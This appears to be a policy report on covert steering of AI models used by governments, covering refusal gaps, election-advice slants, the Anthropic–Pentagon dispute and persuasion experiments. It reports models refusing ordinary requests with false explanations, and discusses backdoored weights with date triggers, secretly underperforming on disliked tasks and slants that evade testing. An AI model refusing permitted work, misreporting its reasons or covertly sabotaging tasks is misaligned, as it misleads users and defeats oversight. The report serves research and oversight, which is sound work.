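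The models refused 14% of the requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% and 59%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% and 30%. Grok 4 Fast refused none in either group. The study's text reports gaps similar to Llama's for DeepSeek's two models, which refused 4% and 30%, and 7% and 35%. But a table in the study lists several of the rates for permissive places under different names, with what look like DeepSeek's figures listed as Google's. This doesn't affect the overall gap, but it makes rankings of the developers less reliable.

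The refusals often came with false reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to make a flyer about Saudi Arabia's crown prince on the grounds that it could not criticise "any other specific political leader", but it made the flyer all five times for both Trump and King Charles. The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable, and the contradictory replies about South Africa also suggest this.

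The Board says it cannot tell whether these refusals come from deliberate edits or from patterns the models learned, and Nicolas Suzor, the member who led the work, repeats this in *An Export We Don’t Want*. The researchers reached the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, switched off those services' optional filters, and supplied their own neutral system prompt, so the instructions and filters in the companies' consumer chatbots can't explain the gap. They also asked their questions from Australia, so the refusals were not simply compliance with the law where the user was.

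Taiwan does not punish criticism of its leaders, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about it and only 7.5% of those about the other permissive places. A developer that wanted to respect local speech laws would have no reason to cause this, but a model might well do it if it had learned from its training to treat anything near the dispute with China as delicate. General caution about users' safety could also explain many of the refusals, since a protest flyer in Riyadh can get someone arrested. The gap also appears in models from competing companies, which are more likely to share training text and habits of caution than secret orders.

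Waight, Yang and colleagues combined six studies in *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026). They found state-coordinated Chinese news in public collections of training text, ran training experiments with it, tested commercial models, and compared countries. The less open a country's media, the more the models' answers in its language favoured the people in power. The researchers acknowledge in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* that none of the six studies could prove alone that state media control influences models. Together, the studies make a good case that a government can slant a foreign company's model without contacting the company, by controlling what its newspapers print.

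Governments may still ask developers to change a model's answers. *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box* (Asare-Kyei, 2026), written by a member of the Board, reports that the Board filed freedom of information requests about official pressure on chatbots in five countries in the summer of 2026, and that all five were declined. A deliberate edit would normally show up as a difference between a model's answers before and after it. The Board has only one set of answers, from a single month, so it would need to repeat the test on successive versions to detect an edit.

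### Slants measured in 2026

A 2026 test of voting advice also has no before-and-after comparison. On 21 October, a research group called Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American elections. It asked about each election three times, through the companies' APIs with web search on, and told the models not to hedge. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林承志, 2026) reports that when GPT picked a candidate from one of the two main parties, it chose the Democrat 97% of the time, while Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. These percentages exclude refusals, which made up 313 of GPT's 1,437 answers and 375 of Grok's. Counting every answer, GPT recommended a Democrat 75% of the time and Grok a Republican 66% of the time. The companies' ordinary chat apps refused to answer the same question.

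GPT's and Grok's slants seem to have different causes. In a trial of 30 races with search switched off, GPT still chose the Democrat 24 times and a Republican once, and refused five times. Grok refused 27 times and chose the Democrat in the other three, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, who worked on the study, concludes that GPT's preference is mostly in its weights, and that Grok's depends on what it searches for and finds. Grok drew on X in 41% of its answers, a conservative Christian voting guide in 39%, and the conservative group Turning Point Action's site in 23%.

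Convovo also found about 1,240 tokens (pieces of text) in each Grok request that it had not written and could not read or remove. These could be instructions to prefer conservative sources, which would be covert steering, but they could equally be technical directions for using the search tool. Willison (2025) found signs that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a hidden system prompt in its API too, so hidden text alone is weak evidence of a political aim. A slant in the sources can also be unplanned. Stanford APARC reports that when the researchers Hall and Miyazaki gave a model access to X in a study of Japanese politics, its recommendations moved to the left.

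A year earlier Grok had appeared to lean the other way. In November 2025 users posted screenshots in which it recommended a straight Democratic ticket in Virginia, and *Grok Recommends Voting Democrat When Given Sample Ballots* (2025), from the conservative outlet PJ Media, reports a similar result for a ballot measure in California. The difference in answers doesn't show that xAI then changed the model to suit Musk, who has spent more than $445 million supporting Republicans, because nobody asked the two versions the same questions under the same conditions. The screenshots also cover only a handful of questions, and they concern different elections.

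*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) looked for signs of Musk's interests in Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's model. It compared Grokipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it for nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half the Democrats. On both sites, the author seemed more conservative when the politician was more conservative, but the effect was about twice as strong on Grokipedia, so its biographies of the most liberal politicians read as further left than Wikipedia's. Biographies of Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money were not slanted further. This is some evidence that the model doesn't favour its owner's candidates, at least in these biographies, but it doesn't show how the model would describe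 a rule that costs xAI money.

### Do exposure, competition and staff deter vendors?

The Grok cases show that a few people can quickly change a model's political answers. According to xAI, one employee did so with a single line in February 2025, and another change in May got past the review that was supposed to prevent it. The cases also show that motive is hard to establish even when everyone agrees that a change occurred. None of them involved a government decision, so none shows that a vendor has secretly steered one. The next section examines the Pentagon's worry about a hypothetical case, in which a vendor alters its model in wartime.

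In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement on AI companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, dismisses the FTC's premise as speculative and contrasts it with the pattern that the Oversight Board measured. "Speculative" seems too strong, because in February 2025 someone at xAI secretly altered its model's prompt to protect Musk and Trump. But the word fairly describes the claim that companies do this routinely.

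There are decent reasons to expect that developers don't covertly steer their models' political answers. Users and reporters exposed Grok's "white genocide" replies within hours, and xAI had to explain itself publicly. Competitors also exploit such incidents, as OpenAI's Sam Altman did when he mocked xAI on X before it had issued its statement. Customers who learn of a slant can switch to another product, as the America First Policy Institute argues in its case for compulsory disclosure. Employees who helped build the slant might talk to a journalist or later testify in court. For a large company, the profit from influencing one rule would have to justify these risks.

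The institute also raises the main objection, that Google's changes came to light only because they were "too clumsy with basic historical fact". Most people can recognize a wrong picture of George Washington, but no such familiar fact shows which liability rule is correct. The May instruction was just as clumsy, because it affected answers to questions about baseball. If it had applied only to questions about South Africa, users would have seen a slanted answer on a disputed subject, and many would have blamed the training data.

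So a list of exposed cases will contain mostly crude ones, however many subtle ones there are. Suppose, using invented figures, that developers had made ten subtle changes, each with an independent 5% chance of coming to light. The chance that the public would know about none of them is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. The public would also know of none if developers had made no subtle changes. The lack of known subtle cases is therefore less reassuring than it seems, but it is not evidence that hidden steering is common.

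People sometimes notice subtle changes but can't find the cause. This happened when Grok's answers about Musk stayed soft after February, and when Convovo noticed extra text in its requests. Regular testing would at least help to date a change. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) describes how researchers put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024, partly to follow the models across updates. A similar programme could reveal a sudden shift on AI liability, but only if it included questions on that subject.

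For exposure to deter a vendor, it also has to have consequences. About a week after Grok praised Hitler, the Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and the Pentagon has since put Grok on its internal AI portal. The FTC's proposed statement mentions xAI only once, in a footnote about how companies advertise their accuracy, according to a critical article in The New Republic. Perhaps the Pentagon judged that xAI had fixed the problem, or that the chatbot on X had little to do with the version the Pentagon would use. Either way, xAI's competitors could see that a company can still get government business after a public scandal.

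An agency also lacks the conditions that exposed Grok so fast. Thousands of strangers read Grok's replies on X, asked it the same questions and posted the results. In the liability example, perhaps a dozen people see the summaries, the drafts are confidential, and reporters and other outsiders can't check the result by asking the model the same question about the same comments. An official who suspected something would first have to raise it with colleagues who had been using the same summaries for weeks, and then with Vendor A.

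## Can a vendor alter a model that is already running inside a government?

In March 2026 the Pentagon told a federal court that Anthropic, whose model Claude it was using for military work, might disable or change the model during a war. Anthropic replied that it had no means of doing so. Before any court ruled, the government had largely stopped arguing that Anthropic could alter a running system, but it still worried that the company could hide something in the next version. Two courts have since ruled, one for Anthropic and one for the government.

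### The contract and the two lawsuits

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security customers. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine could choose a target and fire without a human decision. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not yet account for AI. Judge Rita Lin sets out this undisputed history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

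On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. *Anthropic sues the Pentagon after being labeled a threat to national security* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials had historically kept the supply-chain risk label for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

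| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announces the label |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally applies the label under two laws, section 3252 of the defence code and a broader 2018 act on supply-chain security |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in San Francisco over the first law and Trump's order, and in a Washington appeals court over the 2018 act |
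| 26 March | San Francisco: Lin suspends Trump's order and the section 3252 label |
| 8 April | Washington: the court refuses to suspend the 2018-act label, but speeds up the case |
| 27 August | San Francisco: Lin rules for Anthropic on most claims and sets aside the section 3252 label |
| 25 September | Washington: the court upholds the 2018-act label by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Washington: Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

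The label under the 2018 act therefore still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work on them. On 20 November, when the full court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would. The government also appealed Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

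### From a kill switch to a poisoned update

The government's March filing warned that Anthropic "could attempt to disable its technology or preemptively alter the behavior" of Claude, before or during military operations, if the company felt someone was crossing its red lines (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*). The claim came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who was also negotiating the contract. Michael added that Claude might "drift", or get worse as Anthropic fed it new data, and that the Pentagon would be running a black box that could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

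Michael's distrust arose partly because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company didn't object to that use.

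Axios' *Anthropic* reports that Anthropic answered the technical claim in an April brief. The company said it had no visibility into deployed models, no technical ability to control them and no "kill switch". It also said the Pentagon could test models before deploying them. In a sworn statement to the San Francisco court, the head of its government business said that once Anthropic hands a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, the company cannot open the model, change it, shut it down or read the prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. A deployed model also can't drift, because its weights stay fixed. To change them, Anthropic has to train a replacement model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before approving.

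The government offered no evidence against this account. A week after warning that Anthropic might shut Claude off mid-operation, Michael signed a second statement that discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". Judge Lin concluded that the fear of interference during an operation was "entirely unfounded".

Her finding rests on an Anthropic executive's statement, which she accepted because the government did not contradict it. Nobody inspected the systems for the court. But the Pentagon had good reason to report a remote connection if it had found one. It was already auditing Anthropic's software for intrusions, and it has not said that the audit found any. The lawyers Michael Endrias and Alan Rozenshtein, whom Nolan quotes, also thought it contradictory to call Claude an urgent threat and keep using it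 for another six months. The Pentagon might reply that removing Claude at once would have been worse, since the military was reportedly using it to process intelligence in the war with Iran.

### Where the model runs

Anthropic's account describes the Pentagon's systems, and other agencies often use models under quite different arrangements. A developer's ability to change a model after deployment depends mostly on who controls the computers it runs on.

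| | Vendor's own servers | Government cloud | Isolated classified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | Developer or vendor | Usually a cloud company, on servers set aside for government | The agency or its contractor |
| Who installs a new version | Developer or vendor, at any time | Usually the cloud company, often after the agency approves it | The agency or its contractor, from a copy carried in |
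| Who can see the questions and answers | The vendor, within limits set by the contract | The agency, perhaps the cloud company, and the developer only if the set-up allows it | The agency and cleared contractors |
| What the developer can change after delivery | Weights, prompts, filters and routing | Little, unless it also runs the service | Nothing until the next version |

The agency in the liability example is in the first column, so Vendor A can use any of the methods described earlier and could also cut off the service. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) experienced a mild form of this dependence in 2025. The ordinary commercial Claude it was using refused some of its prompts, and the agency had to wait for Anthropic and its partners to fix the problem. Nothing in the court record suggests malice, but the companies could evidently change how Claude responded to the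 CDC after the agency had started using it.

A government cloud can keep the developer away from the model, but it gives the cloud company some of the same opportunities to alter it. That company may have interests of its own. Google, for example, sells cloud services, makes the competing model Gemini and has invested in Anthropic. If Google supplies both Gemini and the cloud it runs on, the developer and the operator are the same company. The buyer has to find out which arrangement it has, because a contract can say "government cloud" in either case. Purchasing terms can require notice of changes, and secure hardware can help to show which model is running; later sections examine both.

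Whoever runs the platform can also withdraw a model. On 27 February the General Services Administration told agencies that it was suspending Claude on USAi, the shared AI service that the government runs.

To run a model on an isolated network, staff carry in a copy of its weights and load it onto computers with no outside connection, so the developer can't send it new instructions or see what anyone asks. A contractor who maintains the software inside may still be able to edit the system prompt or the search ranking. Anthropic's evidence that it lacks access does not cover what a contractor such as Palantir could do.

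### Why a sealed network can still run a slanted model

Running a model on an isolated network prevents later changes from outside, but it does not remove behaviour already trained into the weights, which needs no signal from the developer. In the sleeper-agents experiment, the trigger was a year mentioned in the prompt, and classified documents also contain dates. If a developer had trained a model to play down one option whenever a certain subject came up, the model would still do so on an isolated network.

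The developer would have much less control over the result, though. It would have to choose the slant months ahead, without knowing exactly what officials would be working on. It also could not see whether the slant was working or remove it if someone became suspicious. The developer would struggle to plan interference with one particular raid this way. AI liability and chip exports are easier targets, because a developer knows years in advance that it will care about them.

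The Pentagon also needs new versions of Claude, and the Washington court used this point to answer Anthropic's argument about the kill switch. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a version, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quotes the ruling. Isolation therefore gives the developer only one opportunity per delivery to change the model's behaviour, and the Pentagon decides when to install each version.

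That leaves the Pentagon's own testing as the main protection. Its testers give the model prompts that resemble real tasks, then compare its answers with people's answers and with a baseline for the model. Judge Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that these tests would miss a planted flaw. But she was ruling on what the lawyers had filed, and published experiments give more reason to doubt the tests. For example, most attempts to expose the narrow loyalties that Lamerton and Roger studied by questioning the model failed. Lin also wrote that many defence software suppliers could try to slip in unwanted functions "without detection, if they wanted to".

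At the May hearing in Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas asked the lawyers to set aside the kill switch, because the Pentagon would still worry that "the model is unpredictable" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But an unpredictable model can fail without anyone tampering with it, and every large language model is hard to predict. The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude itself was no riskier than any other black-box model. Replacing Claude with Gemini, Grok or ChatGPT makes the Pentagon safer from hidden changes only if Anthropic is more likely to make them than the companies behind those models.

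The government says that Anthropic is more likely to do so because it refused the contract term, questioned an operation and criticised the Pentagon in public. The government's lawyer told the Washington court that Anthropic might announce new red lines. Lin did not see how open disagreement made sabotage likely, particularly from a company that had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. She also doubted that officials believed the threat was real. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that "we are very close here" on a new contract, and the government later discussed working with the company on its Mythos model. She found that officials were punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The Washington majority found no such link, holding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term that the Pentagon considered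 essential.

### Open refusals and hidden changes

Most of what the Pentagon objected to was in the open. The limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on Claude Gov. Claude also refuses certain tasks because of its training, but a user can see a refusal and try another tool. Neither practice is covert steering. It would be covert steering if Anthropic had trained Claude to accept a surveillance task and secretly do it badly, because the official would get a plausible plan and have no reason to look elsewhere.

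Training a model in broad values is harder to classify. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution" that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. A buyer who reads those principles learns roughly what the model will weigh, but can't tell whether it will refuse a given task, do it fully or slant its advice. Such a slant would be a bias, not covert steering, unless someone at Anthropic intended it.

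Even an openly stated limit can make a supplier unsuitable. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, stresses the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). Michael said that Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon call the company in real time whenever it needed an exception to a red line. A commander could reasonably reject that arrangement without suspecting sabotage. Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, but she objected to the label and the government-wide ban.

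The courts reached different results partly because the two laws define a supply-chain risk differently. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read it as aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at a company's open position on contract terms. The 2018 act covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. The majority in Washington held that this definition includes well-meant restrictions, because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, which is narrower.

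Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate", listed alongside "sabotage", implies deception, and that the act does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on its product. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the majority's reading gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

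Neither court found that Anthropic had tampered with Claude, and neither decided whether the Pentagon's tests would catch a hidden change. The Washington court asked only whether Hegseth had enough support for seeing a risk, and said that weighing the dangers of a new technology was his job.

The majority's reading could also make concealment more attractive. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. A developer could avoid the label by signing the contract and secretly training its model to do poorly on the tasks it objected to. The government seems to have recognised that a signed contract would not prevent this. It told Lin that Anthropic could secretly alter the model in advance whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon, and she took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have spared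 the company.

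## How far can a slanted model shift the people who rely on it?

The Anthropic lawsuits were mainly about whether a developer might slant a model, and they didn't settle how much a slanted model would change its users' decisions. Researchers have measured this in experiments, nearly always with members of the public recruited online. When a hidden instruction makes a model take one side, participants' answers typically move towards that side by several percentage points, sometimes by ten or more. Many participants don't notice the slant.

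### Writing and deciding with a slanted assistant

In an early experiment on autocomplete, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone, and the rest had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. A hidden prompt steered its suggestions towards arguing either that social media is good or that it is bad. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The assistant had more influence on people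 who rushed, but it also influenced those who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) covers two later experiments by some of the same researchers, with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those whose autocomplete favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to the autocomplete's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote without help (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of autocomplete users who accepted none of the suggestions, so an official who rewrites every sentence of a model's draft may still absorb some of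 the draft's slant.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a task closer to government work: playing a mayor who divides leftover funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Each participant made a first budget, discussed it with a chatbot and then made a final one. The chatbot was a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, and participants didn't know which version they had. About half asked it what it thought of the budget. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education's share of the money by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. All four changes were statistically significant compared with those of participants who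 used the neutral version.

### Models instructed to persuade

The largest set of experiments measured how far a model can move people when its only task is to persuade them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults each discuss a political issue with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, they moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimate that a model combining the most persuasive prompt, training and other settings would move people 15.9 points. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

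An official is more likely to read a memo than to debate a chatbot for nine minutes. The researchers also tested something closer to a memo, a 200-word persuasive message written by GPT-4o. A conversation with the same model was 2.94 points (41%) more persuasive, which implies that the message had an effect of about 7 points.

Every model has some political leanings even when no one steers it, and *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether those leanings are enough to influence people. In the study, 1,523 Americans held three-minute conversations with models about proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, then chose to support or oppose each one. On each subject, the researchers used the models that had leaned furthest left or right in earlier tests. Some models received a hidden system prompt to argue their side,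 while others were told only to stay on topic and behave naturally. The steered models moved people's answers 10.6 percentage points more than the unsteered ones, which had no detectable effect.

A vendor that wanted to influence officials therefore could not rely on its model's ordinary leanings, at least in short conversations. It could, though, get a substantial effect by adding a short instruction to the system prompt, one of the easiest places to make a change. However, the steered models argued for their side, and an agency would be more suspicious of a summary that did the same.

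### Order, emphasis and missing evidence

A model can influence a reader through what it emphasizes, without seeming to argue. In the mayor experiment, the liberal, conservative and neutral chatbots used much the same rhetorical techniques, such as appeals to values and authority, but stressed different aspects of the budget. The conservative chatbot talked more about security and the liberal one more about fairness. A memo that dwelt on what strict liability would cost developers would influence its reader in the same way.

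The amount of evidence matters too. Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight persuasion strategies and found that models were most persuasive when told to supply facts. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Suppose a memo gives ten sound facts for the safe harbour and two for strict liability. At that rate, the eight extra facts would correspond to about 2.4 points more persuasion, and someone who checked all twelve would find no errors. Vendor A would have little reason to lie, because telling one model to use fabricated information did not make it significantly more persuasive. But asking for more facts could introduce errors that a fact-checker could catch, because the share of accurate claims from a recent version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to pack in facts.

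The order in which a model lists options may also influence the reader. Earlier research on menus and default settings found that order affects people's choices, but none of these experiments varied only the order of options in a model's answer.

Omission is harder for a reviewer to correct than order or wording. People using the slanted autocomplete could see each suggestion and reject it, but an official can't find an omitted comment by reading the summary more carefully. The official would have to return to the original comments or hear about the missing argument from someone else.

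### What different models find in the same policy

Models omit things without being asked to, and models from different vendors omit different things. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) gave six commercial models the same instructions to score AI policies from 0 to 100 on how far each addressed five aims: national security, safety, civil rights, competition and industrial policy. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 both gave the European Union's Digital Markets Act 100 for competition, but for industrial policy Gemini gave it 2.5 and Grok gave it 0. GPT-5.2 gave the AI provisions of a US defence bill 46 for safety and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them 43.75, while DeepSeek-V3.2 gave them zero for both competition and civil rights.

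*When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on a task much like an agency's work, interpreting a Biden-era rule on which countries could have access to the most powerful American AI. All three identified the rule as a national security document. When given a detailed checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also found the rule's provisions on cybersecurity, compliance and audits, but Grok still treated it mainly as an export control. An official who relied on Grok's analysis might not have learned that the rule required any oversight.

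This doesn't show that xAI steered Grok. Carvão and colleagues say they cannot tell whether such differences come from training data, later training or product design, and they tested only one way of asking. They judged the commercial models against their own scoring system, which compares a policy's text with written definitions of the aims. That system tends to give middling scores, so the comparison may make the commercial models look more extreme than they are. The paper groups the Chinese model Kimi with the models that spread their scores widely, but the article groups it with those that gave many zeros. For the paper's larger test, on 883 documents, the only commercial models with reported results are GPT-5.2 and Kimi, so the test can't confirm the pattern for Grok.

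Even so, vendors' models differ enough that a moderate, deliberate omission could be mistaken for one model's normal reading of a document. An agency could give the same document to models from two vendors and look into any point that only one mentions, though this would miss anything both leave out.

The same product can also give different answers to different people. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, describes an audit of ChatGPT in the last days before the midterms, using the accounts of 160 users in five states with close Senate races. Each question was asked four times from each account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models then rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side), with no indication of which answers had used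 memory.

In an audit of ChatGPT, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party when memory was on, a small shift of roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in response to only 2 of 576 requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since their sources and tone hardly changed. The results are preliminary, and the audit did not test whether the answers changed anyone's vote.

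Nobody has suggested that OpenAI aimed the personalised answers at any political result. But an agency that tests a chatbot from a new account may not see the answers its staff get after months of use. If those answers lean slightly towards what officials already think, officials may also find them more convincing than they should.

### Do warnings or expertise help?

Telling people that a model is slanted seems to do little to reduce its influence. In the second of the Williams-Ceci experiments, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified crops or fracking, weeks after the researchers had recorded their opinions. The researchers warned some participants beforehand that the autocomplete was biased and told others immediately afterwards, but Dolan reports that neither message reduced the shift in opinion. In the mayor experiment,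 54% of the people with a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased, and they shifted about as much as those who did not, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from recognising the bias.

People are also worse at noticing a slant they agree with. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, 30% of participants who disagreed with the assistant said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 10% of those who agreed with it. Officials who already preferred the safe harbour would therefore be the least likely to notice Vendor A's slant, although Vendor A would also have less to gain from influencing them.

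Evidence is mixed on whether knowing about AI protects people from a slanted model. Fisher and colleagues found that Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people were less affected on one type of topic, with weaker signs of this elsewhere. But this group was small and rated its own knowledge. Aldahoul and colleagues had a larger sample and found that familiarity with language models, interest in politics and news habits made no difference. Their participants did move less when a model argued against their own party. A firm prior commitment may therefore give some protection, but few officials are likely to have a party loyalty on a subject such as negligence standards.

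None of these experiments tested whether expertise in the subject helps. A lawyer who has spent ten years on product liability would probably notice that a memo barely mentions injured people. She would be less likely to notice that the model had left one hospital's account of a failed diagnosis out of a summary of 40,000 comments, because she is relying on the summary instead of reading the comments herself.

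Agencies could instead ask staff to form their own view before they see the model's, but this may help less than expected. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people first judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their judgement in 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them and in 0.3% of those where it agreed. People may hold a quick impression of some faces much more loosely than a considered view of a legal rule, but these participants formed a view first and still often changed it when the AI disagreed.

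### What a small slant adds up to

Suppose the agency removes the duplicates from its 40,000 comments and has 10,000 left. Vendor A's model recommends whether staff should answer each one individually. If steering changes 2% of the recommendations, or 200, and reviewers catch half of those, 100 changed recommendations remain. In general, the number remaining is the total number of recommendations, times the share that steering changes, times the share of those changes that reviewers miss. All the figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them.

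| Recommendations changed by steering | Share of those that reviewers catch | Altered recommendations left, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50% | 25 |
| 2% | 90% | 20 |
| 2% | 50% | 100 |
| 2% | 2.5% | 195 |
| 10% | 50% | 500 |

Reviewers would probably catch fewer than half of the altered recommendations. If they reread only 5% of the comments and recognise half of the altered recommendations among them, they catch 2.5% of the total.

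How much the remaining 100 matter depends on which comments they concern. Random errors would fall mostly on comments of little consequence, but a vendor slanting the model would target the ones with the best evidence.

Reviewers could learn more by recording which side each mistake favoured. Suppose the model also makes 500 honest mistakes, half of which happen to favour Vendor A's position. Reviewers who catch half of all mistakes would correct 225 that favoured Vendor A and 125 that did not, a split that chance would almost never produce. If they caught only 2.5%, they would correct about 11 and 6. Honest mistakes alone would favour Vendor A at least that strongly about one time in six, so the agency would have little reason to investigate.

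The rule itself is a single decision, and a slanted briefing's effect on it depends on how close the decision already was. Suppose five officials vote independently, the majority decides, and each has a 50% chance of backing the safe harbour. If the briefing raises each official's chance to 60%, about the shift that steering produced in three-minute conversations, the chance of a majority for the safe harbour rises from 50% to 68%. If the briefing instead raises each official's chance from 10% to 20%, the chance of a majority is still below 6%.

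### From volunteers to agencies

The effect on real officials could be much smaller. The political experiments used volunteers from the public rather than officials, legislative staff or analysts. The volunteers spent a few minutes on a question in which they had no stake, with no colleagues to consult. The slants were also strong. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a forceful one to see what was possible, and 86% of the full sentences their assistant suggested took the intended side. A vendor trying to hide its slant would probably use a milder one and have less effect.

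Officials also hear from people who want them to decide differently. In the liability case, consumer groups and injured people's lawyers would lobby the agency directly. They could also check whether the agency answered their comments in the published rule, and sue if it didn't. These checks are much weaker for an intelligence assessment or an internal memo that outsiders never see. Outside objections also tend to come late, after staff have spent months developing one option and neglecting the others.

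The effect could also be larger than these experiments suggest. The autocomplete and mayor experiments used models that are several generations old, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models tend to be somewhat more persuasive. An official may also use the same assistant every day for a year, and the experiments didn't measure whether the influence builds up or wears off with that much use.

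Human advisers' biases differ from person to person and partly cancel out, but a whole office may rely on the same model. A shift too small to notice in any one official could still move every draft in the same direction. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* says that a biased model used by very many people could shift a whole population's position on a policy.

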